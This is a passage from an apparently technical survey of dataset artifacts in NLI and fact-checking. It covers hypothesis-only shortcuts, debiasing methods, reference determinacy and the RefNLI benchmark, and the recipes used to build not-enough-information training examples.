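The strongest clues were for the "refuted" label. In the training data, 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 88 percent for "failed to" and 90 percent for "yet to". The clues for NEI were much weaker. Claims containing the top phrase for NEI, "worked with", had that label only 40 percent of the time, compared with about a quarter of all training claims. One might expect the opposite from SNLI, where neutral sentences have a recognisable style. The difference is probably because SNLI's workers had to write a neutral sentence on purpose, whereas a FEVER claim received the NEI label only when a later annotator couldn't settle it.

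*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, a stronger model, which scored 61.5 percent from the claims alone and 88.9 percent with the evidence. Careful dataset construction can remove most of the problem. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds tables as evidence, a claim-only model scored 58 percent, barely above the 56 percent that comes from always choosing the most common verdict.

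### Whether models take the shortcut

A high hypothesis-only score proves that the data contain a shortcut. It doesn't prove that a model with access to the premise takes it.

Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of this by splitting each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. DIIN, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI's test set and 72.7 percent on the hard part, compared with 86.5 percent overall. On MultiNLI's matched test set, it scored 87.6 and 64.1 percent. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues built a harsher split, whose hard examples contain only clues that point to the wrong label. In one hard example, the hypothesis describes "a gentleman with no chest hair" getting through a toilet seat. The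 premise entails it, but "no" suggests a contradiction. RoBERTa scored 98.9 percent on their easy SNLI examples and 75.8 percent on the hard ones.

These gaps are suggestive, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as subtler inferences or doubtful labels. Changing the premise while leaving the hypothesis alone is a better test. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, for the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they moved the girl from a green field to the Sahara. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data got about 73 percent of the rewritten pairs right. They conclude that the model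 does use the premise, and that a strong hypothesis-only score should be treated only as a warning sign.

Their average obscures one poor result. When they rewrote the premise of a contradiction so that it entailed the hypothesis, RoBERTa was right 90 percent of the time, but when they did the same for a neutral pair, it was right only 42 percent of the time. There were 50 examples of each, so the figures are rough, but the difference is large. RoBERTa often failed to recognise support for an originally neutral hypothesis, even after the new premise supplied the missing detail. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets, and found that models may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

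To stop fact-verification models from guessing the label from the claim alone, Schuster and colleagues took claims with their evidence and, for each, wrote a second claim and second evidence that had the same relation but stated the opposite fact. They then paired each claim with both pieces of evidence, one supporting it and one refuting it, so a claim-only model can only guess. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3 percent on the new pairs, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They left out the "not enough info" (NEI) label because examples with that label are easy to generate, so the test can't show whether models confuse unsupported claims with contradicted ones.

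A checker that guesses the label from the claim's wording makes predictable mistakes. If a restaurant's record says "closed Mondays for staff training", it supports the claim "closes on Mondays to train its staff", but the purpose clause makes the claim look unsupported. The record also supports "does not open on Mondays", but the negation makes that claim look contradicted. If the WiFi field is empty, "has no WiFi" is unsupported, but the "no" makes it look contradicted. The correct verdict can also change while the wording stays the same. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won in July 2019. The phrase "failed to" suggests "refuted" both before and after her win.

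### Removing the shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples from the training data can create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction containing "no", for example, leaves the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can then learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Deletion also removes examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance the words across the labels than remove them, because the individual examples are correct and the problem is how the words are distributed.

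Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried deletion anyway, but mostly targeted phrases of several words, such as "There are no", so that "no" itself would remain in other contexts. They argue that this avoids both problems, though they didn't retrain a hypothesis-only classifier on the reduced data to see whether new clues had appeared. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to guess the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and the model learns to make that guess fail while still labeling the full pair correctly. In the strongest version, they gave extra weight to examples with known clues in some parts of the training and to examples without them in others, and adjusted the weights as training went on. The table shows their results for InferSent, an older NLI model, on SNLI.

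| Training | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Deleting examples with strong clues | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial with adjusted weights | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The last method gains eight points on hard examples and loses nineteen on easy ones. Easy examples can still be solved by reading the premise, so the loss suggests either that the original model had been guessing many of them or that the training damaged its ability to interpret the hypothesis. Liu, Zheng and colleagues suspected such damage in the plain adversarial version. Deletion also has limits, since its strictest setting left only 4 percent of SNLI's training data and the setting in the table slightly lowered InferSent's accuracy on MultiNLI's hard examples.

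Another approach keeps all the examples but gives more weight to those that go against the clues. Zhang and colleagues weighted each example by 1/P(*y* | *h*), where P(*y* | *h*) is the probability that a hypothesis-only model assigns to the correct label *y*. Suppose the model gives a hypothesis with a purpose clause a 90 percent chance of being neutral and a 5 percent chance of being entailed. The example gets a weight of about 1.1 if it is neutral and 20 if it is entailed. Small errors in low probabilities change the weights greatly, so Zhang and colleagues added a smoothing term.

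They tested the method on datasets other than the training set, which is fairer because artifacts help a model on test data made the same way as its training data. With the heaviest smoothing, a DIIN model trained on MultiNLI improved from 41.2 to 48.8 percent on JOCI and from 56.7 to 58.4 percent on SICK, but fell from 76.2 to 71.5 percent on MultiNLI's own matched set. The gains for a model trained on SNLI were smaller. Schuster and colleagues used a related weighting on FEVER and raised BERT's accuracy on their balanced pairs from 58.3 to 61.6 percent, which is still poor.

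Ensemble methods train the main model alongside a deliberately biased one. The version called product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the results to add up to one, and computes the training loss from them. Suppose the main model starts out giving every label the same probability for the hypothesis with the purpose clause. If the correct label is neutral, the product gives it 90 percent, so the loss is small (0.1) and the main model learns little. If the correct label is entailment, the product gives it only 5 percent and the loss is 3.0, so the main model has to learn to use the premise. After training, the main model is used alone.

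*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this method, with a hypothesis-only ELECTRA as the biased model. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) applied ensembles with claim-only models to FEVER. One version scored 90.3 percent on the ordinary development set and 87.8 percent on a challenge set for claim-only bias. These methods correct only the biases that the biased model or the list of phrases captures.

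Contrastive data address the problem directly by pairing one claim with two sources that call for different verdicts. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced VitaminC, which draws on more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact, along with synthetic ones. The versions before and after a revision are nearly identical, but one supports the claim and the other doesn't. A model can't tell the two cases apart from the claim alone, so it has to read the evidence closely. Training on VitaminC improved accuracy by 10 percent on adversarial fact verification and by 6 percent on adversarial NLI. Of these remedies, contrastive pairs come closest to teaching what a checker needs to do, but someone has to find or write the second source.

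### Large language models

Large language models may still be affected by SNLI's artifacts when they label NLI pairs from a prompt, without being trained on SNLI for the task. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI hypotheses. Its accuracy was 96.3 percent on the easy hypotheses and 85.6 percent on the hard ones. The drop was largest for neutral, from 94.3 to 74.3 percent. For contradiction, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 92.1 percent.

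This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was guessing from the wording, because a neutral hypothesis without an added motive or modifier may simply be closer to the disputed boundary with entailment. Ignatev and colleagues tested for guessing more directly by replacing every premise with "Something is happening." A model that can still recover the original labels must be getting them from the hypotheses. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI recovered 51.4 percent of the easy labels and 28.1 percent of the hard ones, which is clear evidence of guessing. They didn't run this test on the text-only GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged hypotheses against images generated from that sentence, it recovered 45.5 percent of the easy labels and 37.0 percent of the hard ones, a much smaller gap.

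LLMs also write training data, which can contain worse artifacts than human-written data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers received. A hypothesis-only BERT model scored between 86 and 96 percent on the LLM-written data, compared with 72 percent on the human-written data. A simple classifier using ten words scored above 60 percent on each LLM's data, while on SNLI ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label.

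Many of the clues are familiar. In GPT-4's data, 85 percent of the occurrences of both "to" and "enjoying" are in neutral hypotheses. In Mistral's data, "may" and "could" are signs of neutral. GPT-4 often used the phrase "swimming in a pool" for contradictions, and it occurs more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training hypotheses. Other clues came from the SNLI instructions. "Someone" and "catch", both in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis, became signs of neutral in Llama's data, which makes the earlier suspicion about priming more credible.

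Checking the labels by hand would not have exposed this problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7 percent for SNLI. They studied unfiltered output from older models, so newer models and better prompts may reduce the problem. Still, anyone who trains a checker on synthetic claims should run a claim-only baseline first, since it takes little work.

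LLMs can also guess the label without relying on the wording, because they may already judge the hypothesis to be true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) asked models whether each hypothesis was true on its own, then compared those answers with their predictions on the full pairs. The models predicted entailment more often for hypotheses they had judged true. This pattern could have been a coincidence in the data, so the experimenters replaced the premises with random ones that did not entail the hypotheses. A model that relied on the premise would never have answered "entailment", but the models still did, and more often for hypotheses they had judged true.

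A model with this attestation bias reports P(*h*), in the terms of Glickman and colleagues' definition, rather than whether the premise raises it. It will tend to approve claims that are unsupported but true, such as the correct date that a summarizer added when summarizing an article about a London mayoral election. Cleaning up NLI datasets won't help, because the model's estimate of P(*h*) comes from the rest of its training. The experiment dates from 2023, and the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

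*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy drops significantly when the model's belief and the correct label disagree, and tries to make use of this bias. The method replaces the people or things in the premise to produce several versions that the model believes, asks whether the matching hypothesis follows from each, and combines the answers. To test whether "has WiFi" follows from "closes at 22:00", for example, it would ask about several restaurants known to close at that hour. If the model believes that some of them have no WiFi, its beliefs count against entailment. The method improved both accuracy and robustness to the bias, but it would help little in this example if nearly all restaurants have WiFi, because nearly all the answers would still be yes.

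## When the source and the claim concern different things

A model that reads both the source and the claim can still reach the wrong verdict if it assumes they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give an example from SNLI with the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. That is right if both sentences describe the same scene, since a road with a crowd beside it isn't lonely. If they describe different scenes, the pair is neutral, because the race car has no bearing on a man driving somewhere else. Researchers use the term "reference determinacy" for the assumption that the premise and hypothesis refer to the same people, things and events.

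Bowman and colleagues deliberately assumed that both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, because earlier datasets contained pairs with no single correct label. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" conflict only if they are about the same boat. Entailment can depend on the assumption too. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

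Both policies have odd results. Annotators who never assume that two sentences describe the same event will find contradictions only between broad general statements. If they always assume it, they must conclude that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both. For each pair, SNLI's workers were captioning a single photo, which makes the assumption natural and gives almost every pair a definite label.

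In *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), raters compared propositions from one document with a second document about the same event or subject. They decided for themselves whether the two referred to the same thing, rather than assuming that they did. Only 0.2 percent of their labels were contradictions, so few that the researchers merged them with neutral for their main evaluation. Most of the contradictions concerned facts that don't change over time, such as the year the San Francisco 49ers joined the National Football League. The lack of a shared assumption isn't the only reason for the low count, because documents on one subject also mostly agree.

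The assumption that the source and the claim concern the same thing fails when a checker has to retrieve its own evidence. Suppose the claim is that one branch of a restaurant closes at 21:00, and a search returns the page of another branch, which closes at 22:00. That page doesn't show when the first branch closes, so the claim is unsupported. A model trained on SNLI has learned to treat the two branches as one restaurant, so it will probably report a contradiction.

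De Marneffe and colleagues had already addressed this problem in 2008. Without a filter, their system would have compared the diameter of Pluto's moon (about 25 miles) with a claim that Titan measures 5,100 kilometres. The filter they added looked for a counterpart of the hypothesis's main word in the text and checked whether the two sentences shared a topic. Precision on contradictions rose from 55.1 to 61.9 percent, while recall fell from 32.9 to 31.7 percent. They recognised that a better filter would need to account for how common an event is. If two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys give different death tolls, they probably describe different attacks, but two reports that place President Kennedy's assassination in different cities can't both be right.

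### RefNLI

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) introduced RefNLI, the benchmark that tests this problem most directly, in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. They took claims from the development and test sets of FEVER and VitaminC and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each with BM25, a search method based on shared words. They then used a RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets to compare each claim with every sentence in its passages.

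In one test on FEVER's development claims, sentences from the page that the dataset lists as evidence were separated from sentences on other pages, which are mostly irrelevant. RoBERTa should have found little on the other pages to support or contradict a claim, but it predicted contradiction there far more often than entailment, even for true claims.

To build the benchmark, they drew a random sample of pairs in which the sentence came from one of these other pages and RoBERTa had nevertheless predicted entailment or contradiction. They labelled the pairs themselves, one researcher choosing a label and another checking it:

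- *Entailment*: the two texts probably refer to the same thing, and the sentence fully supports the claim.
- *Contradiction*: they probably refer to the same thing, and the sentence makes the claim unlikely to be true.
- *Ambiguous*: it is unclear whether they refer to the same thing, and the label depends on the answer.
- *Neutral*: the sentence can't support or contradict the claim on any reading.

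In one ambiguous pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan first directed a film in 2001, and the sentence begins "In 2009 he made his directorial debut". The sentence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan. In a neutral pair, the claim is that Wales has a region rich in coal, and the sentence is about deposits of rare-earth elements. Coal isn't a rare-earth element, so the sentence is irrelevant to the claim wherever those deposits are. RoBERTa had classified both pairs as contradictions. Three of the researchers independently labelled 102 examples, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.83, which is high for a four-way choice.

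The finished benchmark has 1,143 pairs: 905 neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. RoBERTa had labeled every pair an entailment or a contradiction, so at most 103 of its labels were correct.

Chen and colleagues then trained another model, T5-large, on five NLI datasets, together and separately. Trained on all five, it found 61 of the 66 real contradictions (92.4 percent recall), but it flagged about 387 pairs as contradictions, and some 326 of those flags were wrong (15.8 percent precision). It recognised only 53.9 percent of the neutral pairs. The table gives results for each dataset alone and for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model that received eight worked examples in its prompt. The counts follow from the published percentages, which also imply that the scores cover only the 1,008 pairs left after removing the ambiguous ones.

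| Model and training data | Flagged as contradicted | Correctly flagged (of 66) | Contradiction precision, % | Neutral recall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all five datasets | 387 | 61 | 15.8 | 53.9 |
| T5, SNLI | 738 | 62 | 8.4 | 22.0 |
| T5, MultiNLI | 568 | 62 | 10.9 | 42.2 |
| T5, FEVER | 143 | 9 | 6.3 | 66.7 |
| T5, ANLI | 315 | 60 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| T5, VitaminC | 280 | 55 | 19.6 | 67.4 |
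| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 106 | 39 | 36.8 | 90.5 |

The model trained only on SNLI, where the assumption is strongest, labeled nearly three quarters of the pairs as contradictions. Gemini wrongly labeled far fewer pairs as contradictions, but it missed 27 real contradictions, compared with 5 for the T5 model trained on all the data.

False approvals were also common. The T5 model trained on all five datasets approved about 128 pairs, but only 33 of them were entailments. De Marneffe and colleagues had thought the problem would not affect entailment, because a claim is not entailed if it contains any detail missing from the text.

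These figures are not error rates for ordinary retrieval. The sample includes only pairs that one NLI model, RoBERTa, had labeled as entailment or contradiction, so it leaves out all the irrelevant sentences that RoBERTa correctly labeled neutral. T5 was trained on similar data and probably makes similar mistakes, so the benchmark is especially hard for it. Real contradictions are also rare in the sample, which by itself lowers precision. The comparison of FEVER pages is better evidence that the tendency is general, because it came before this selection.

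### Filtering the training data

If the assumption in the training data causes these errors, removing the examples that depend on it should help. Chen and colleagues used word overlap to guess which examples those were. They divided the number of distinct words that the premise and hypothesis share by the number in the two combined, and discarded every entailment or contradiction example that scored 0.15 or less. They then resampled the neutral examples to keep the labels balanced.

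The race car pair shares only the word "a" out of 17 distinct words, a score of 0.06, so the filter removes it. The filter keeps the boat pair, which shares six words out of eight, although its label depends on the assumption just as much.

After filtering, the model's precision on contradictions rose from 15.8 to 20.3 percent and its recall on neutral pairs rose from 53.9 to 69.1 percent, but its recall on contradictions fell from 92.4 to 84.8 percent. It wrongly labeled about 220 pairs as contradictions, down from about 326, and missed 10 real contradictions, up from 5. Its precision on entailment reached 32.3 percent. The researchers give the starting value as 15.8 percent, but their main results list 25.8, so the smaller gain is more likely to be correct.

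The AUROC for contradiction barely changed, from 90.9 to 91.2 percent. This suggests that the filter mostly made the model less likely to answer "contradiction" and did little to help it tell real contradictions from false ones. Chen and colleagues got about as good a result from a cruder change, leaving MultiNLI out of the mix. Precision on contradictions was then 22.3 percent, recall 90.9 percent and neutral recall 71.9 percent, though the AUROC was slightly lower at 89.6 percent. They report no run with the same number of examples deleted at random, so the experiment is weak evidence that the assumption itself caused the problem.

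### Whether it explains human disagreement

Chen and colleagues also suspected that annotators disagree partly because references are unclear. ChaosNLI is suited to testing this because its 100 annotators per pair were not told to assume a single scene. The researchers examined 500 pairs from its SNLI half and 500 from its MultiNLI half, and found an ambiguous reference in 47 percent of the SNLI pairs and 46 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. The majority label was more often neutral for these pairs and more often entailment or contradiction for the rest, as one would expect if many annotators assume a shared scene only when the sentences give them a reason to.

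Their other evidence is the correlation, across pairs, between the numbers of votes for two labels. They treated a value near −1 as a sign that annotators keep those labels apart, and concluded that people separate contradiction from neutral better when the reference is clear. But the published correlations are closer to −1 for ambiguous pairs than for clear ones (−0.61 against −0.23 on SNLI, and −0.25 against −0.03 on MultiNLI), so either the table's rows are swapped or the conclusion is wrong. The measure is indirect in any case, because the votes on each pair add up to 100 and the correlation depends partly on how common each label is.

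### Newer models

Large language models make the same kind of mistake, though apparently less often. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE, an agent that takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and human checkers confirmed 23 of those. All the systems they tested, which ran on GPT-4o, o3-mini or Llama 3.1, often confused different people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also compared undated facts with facts from other periods. Some false alarms had other causes, such as rounded numbers and translated titles, but they give no count for each cause.

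Even a low error rate matters when a checker reads many passages. One of the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested marked a fact as inconsistent if any of 20 retrieved passages seemed to contradict it. If 2 percent of irrelevant passages produced a false contradiction and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one among 20 such passages would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

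In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, one condition gave the models only passages written for other claims, so the correct response was always to decline. Single judges, and a procedure in which one model audits the quotations that others propose, still gave verdicts on 7 to 14 percent of 300 claims. The researchers don't count all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may have known the answer from its training, but the passages left every one of those claims unsupported. These passages were probably easier to dismiss than RefNLI's, which a search engine picked for their resemblance to the claim.

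*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) checked 2,035 scientific claims against five retrieved sentences each. Its NLI model had 15 percent precision and 89 percent recall on contradictions, and recognised only 5 percent of the claims without enough evidence. The study's own scoring rule largely caused these results, even though they resemble the RefNLI result. The rule added up the model's probabilities for support and for contradiction, compared the two sums and ignored the probability of neutral. For one claim, the model put 97 percent of the weight on neutral, but the verdict was still "support".

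Qwen3 8B, a small language model that read all five sentences together, gave a more informative result, with 77 percent precision and 80 percent recall on contradictions. It correctly labelled 96 percent of the 1,025 claims without enough evidence, and mislabelled 35 as supported and a handful as contradicted. These results are much better than any on RefNLI, but the task was easier in one respect, since the sentences all came from the document the claim was about. The contradicted claims came from one dataset and the claims without enough evidence from another, so differences between the datasets may also have affected the scores.

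Instructions can prevent some of these errors. The judge in *LLMPEDIA* was told to label evidence that doesn't mention the subject "insufficient", never "refuted". According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses the two labels and counts too many claims as false. The audit's finding that under 2 percent of claims were false therefore depends partly on the prompt. The rule can't prevent a judge from confusing two people with the same name. A page about the wrong person contains a statement that seems to conflict with the claim, so a judge can follow the rule and still return "refuted".

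### Resolving references first

A more thorough remedy is to establish what each text refers to before comparing them. Splitting a model's output into claims causes part of the difficulty, because it can separate a sentence from the words that explain it. A checker can't verify "It closes at 21:00" without knowing which restaurant "it" is. Many systems therefore rewrite each claim so that it can stand alone. According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), some systems replace pronouns, some specify which of several things with the same name is meant, and some keep dates and places.

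TriQua stores a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and stores any conditions as separate qualifiers. In one example, the claim is that France's population is 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are that the figure is for 2026 and excludes overseas departments. Including the year gives a checker less reason to treat a figure from another year as a contradiction. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's factuality scores differed from human ones by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two rival methods. The gain is small, and the test doesn't measure how many false contradictions the qualifiers prevent.

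In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge each sentence of a response without first rewriting it, by also reading the sentences before it. In their example, the response introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, recommends "the former" for photography, and then adds "Its body is made of titanium." According to the specifications, the Stellar Pro has a titanium body and the Orbit Lite has an aluminium one, so the claim is supported if "its" refers to the Stellar Pro and contradicted if it refers to the Orbit Lite.

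They tested ContextCheck on sentences that depend on earlier ones, taken from summaries of interviews and council meetings. An answer counted as correct only if the model was also right about a version of the sentence that GPT-5 had rewritten to stand alone. ContextCheck's macro-F1 was 91.4 percent on the interviews and 92.2 percent on the meetings. The best competing model of similar size, HallOumi-8B, scored 80.1 and 79.7 percent. A two-step alternative, in which one program replaced the pronouns and another model checked the result, scored 72.4 percent on the interviews and took slightly longer.

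Resolving references accounts for only part of this lead. When Yin and colleagues removed the earlier sentences from both training and testing, ContextCheck's score on the meetings fell by less than four points, to 88.6 percent, still well above HallOumi's. The rivals also improved little when given the rewritten sentences, in which every reference was explicit. Much of the advantage probably comes from training on summaries of the same kind, with labels from a similar panel of language models. On 14 ordinary benchmarks of single sentences, ContextCheck averaged 73.5 percent and the best rival averaged 72.8.

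ContextCheck also assumes that the supplied source is the right one. It works out what the claim refers to, but in the pair about Sabbir Khan the unclear word, "he", is in the evidence. A checker for retrieved text needs the page each sentence came from and the text before it, which would often be enough to identify who "he" is.

Two systems look for this kind of information. CLAIRE has a "clarify" step that gathers background on similarly named people or things and summarises how they differ. CLAIRE's F1 was highest when it could use both this step and another that explains technical terms. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) breaks a claim into small statements, groups those that share an unidentified person or thing, and tries to identify that person or thing before checking the rest. If such a search fails, the safe verdict is "unsupported", because a conflict with a source about someone else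 is not evidence against the claim.

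## How examples of insufficient evidence are made

A training example for a checker consists of a claim, a source and a verdict. When the source supports or contradicts the claim, annotators can mark the sentences that settle it. An unsupported claim has no such sentences, so the dataset's builders must choose other text as the source. If they always choose it in the same way, a model can learn to recognise that kind of text instead of checking whether it settles the claim. A baseline that sees only the claim won't reveal this problem, because the clue is in the evidence.

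### FEVER and SciFact

Thorne and colleagues asked FEVER's annotators to be cautious about labeling a claim refuted. Evidence that Shakira is a Colombian singer doesn't refute "Shakira is Canadian", since people can hold two citizenships. Annotators should therefore label the claim "not enough information" (NEI) unless Wikipedia has something more explicit, such as a statement that Canada denied her citizenship.

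The 35,639 NEI claims in the training set came without evidence, so Thorne and colleagues trained the same model on two substitutes: a sentence from the Wikipedia page that their search program ranked closest to the claim, or a sentence chosen at random from all of Wikipedia. In tests that supplied the annotated evidence, accuracy was 88.0 percent after training on random sentences and 80.8 percent after training on sentences from the closest pages. But when the system had to find its own evidence, and an answer counted only if the evidence was also right, accuracy was 23.5 percent with random sentences and 32.6 percent with sentences from the closest pages. The model trained on random sentences had learned to associate NEI with off-topic evidence, so it misclassified related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation.

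Unrealistically easy NEI examples can also make newer systems look better than they are. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on claims from FEVER and its adversarial successor, FEVER 2.0. At first the model could search only about 50 annotated sentences per dataset. NEI claims contribute no sentences to such a collection, so it contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 NEI claims. When the model searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages instead, accuracy fell by at least 17 points on both datasets, and the loss was among the NEI claims. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct, because a wider search may turn up evidence that FEVER's annotators missed. They found only 72 percent of the evidence that a more thorough group found.

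*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a more natural source of insufficient evidence, used in SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 scientific claims. Annotators wrote each claim from a sentence in which one paper cites another, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then read the abstract and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. They found evidence in 63 percent of the cited abstracts, which left 516 claims with none. These cases are realistic because each abstract comes from a paper cited on that very point.

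Even so, the evidence alone contained clues to the label. For supported and refuted claims, Wadden and colleagues trained their model on the sentences that annotators had marked. For the other claims, they used the sentences in the abstract worded most like the claim. A model that saw only the claims chose the right label 44.5 percent of the time, little better than the 41 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. A model that saw only the evidence scored 53.3 percent. Wadden and colleagues regard both scores as poor, but the second suggests that the evidence revealed more about the label than the claims did.

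### Six recipes

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) tests how much the choice of evidence matters. Its protocol, NEI-CAP, records how each NEI example was made, then tests whether a model trained on examples made with one method recognises insufficient evidence made with another. The table illustrates six of these methods with an invented claim, "The restaurant's chef was born in Lyon".

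| Recipe | Evidence shown with the claim | What can mislead a model |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "No evidence available." | Fixed wording, or very short text |
| Random irrelevant | "The glacier has shrunk since 1950." | A change of topic |
| Position-biased | "The restaurant opened in 1998", chosen because it opens the restaurant's page | Typical opening sentences |
| High-overlap retrieval miss | "The restaurant's head waiter was born in Lyon." | Shared words that look like support |
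| Cited but not decisive | "The chef learned to cook in Lyon", from an article cited for the claim | A relevant source that looks like proof |
| Missing hop | "Anna Roux is the restaurant's chef", without the sentence that gives her birthplace | One fact out of the two required |

The last three recipes produce what researchers call hard NEI, in which the evidence is closely related to the claim but doesn't settle it. These examples need checking because a search for similar text can easily return a passage that does settle the claim. Two annotators checked 250 retrieval misses and cited passages from SciFact and found that 27 supported or refuted the claim. They judged 195 of the remaining 223 to be hard. After Qiu and colleagues made sure that no claim appeared in both training and testing, only 54 of the hard examples were in the test set.

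### Training on one recipe and testing on another

For the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues built five versions of SciFact, one for each recipe except the missing hop. Each version's test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI pairs, and only the NEI evidence differed between versions. They trained DeBERTa, a language model of the same general type as BERT, on each version and tested it on all five. They also trained it on three mixtures. The easy mixture combined the first three recipes, the hard mixture combined retrieval misses and cited passages, and the balanced mixture combined all five. The table shows the F1 score for the NEI label (NEI-F1) on each test set and the share of the 54 human-checked hard cases that the model recognised.

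| Training evidence for NEI | Placeholder | Position | Random | Retrieval miss | Cited | Recall on 54 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| Retrieval miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
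| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 |
| Easy mixture | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
| Hard mixture | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

Models trained on placeholders recognised every placeholder but none of the hard cases. Qiu and colleagues trained each of three models, including RoBERTa and SciBERT, which was pretrained on scientific text, five times with different random seeds. In all 15 runs, NEI-F1 was 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both kinds of hard NEI.

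When DeBERTa was trained on placeholders, 87 percent of its errors on the hard cases were "supported" labels and 13 percent were "refuted" labels. Qiu and colleagues describe these as high-confidence errors, which is only partly right. The model gave NEI an average probability of 0.013, so it had high confidence that the evidence was sufficient. But it gave "supported" an average of 0.54 and "refuted" 0.45, so it had little confidence about which of those two labels was correct.

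Evidence length probably explains much of what the models learned. Judging from the published averages, the evidence for supported and refuted claims was about 265 tokens long, compared with 2 for a placeholder and about 22 for position-biased evidence. A model could do well on both of these easy types of NEI example by answering NEI whenever the evidence was short, which would explain why models trained on one type did so well on the other.

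Results from another method support this explanation. Qiu and colleagues took claims with decisive evidence and replaced that evidence with other sentences from the same document. Annotators confirmed that 114 of these pairs were hard NEI, and the replacement evidence averaged 24 tokens. DeBERTa trained on placeholders recognised 90 percent of these pairs, although it had missed all 54 longer pairs. RoBERTa and SciBERT, trained on position-biased evidence, recognised every pair. But when given the same claims with the decisive evidence, they chose the right label less than 1 percent of the time, so their perfect recall didn't show that they could judge evidence. Length doesn't explain every result, because SciBERT trained on placeholders recognised none of the short pairs. It had probably learned the placeholder's wording instead.

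Mixing recipes helped only when the mixture included hard examples. The easy mixture combined three recipes but did worse on the hard cases than random evidence alone, while the balanced mixture reached 0.915. Some of that gain may have come from extra training data, since the mixtures combined examples from the separate versions.

### A language model loses an ability it had

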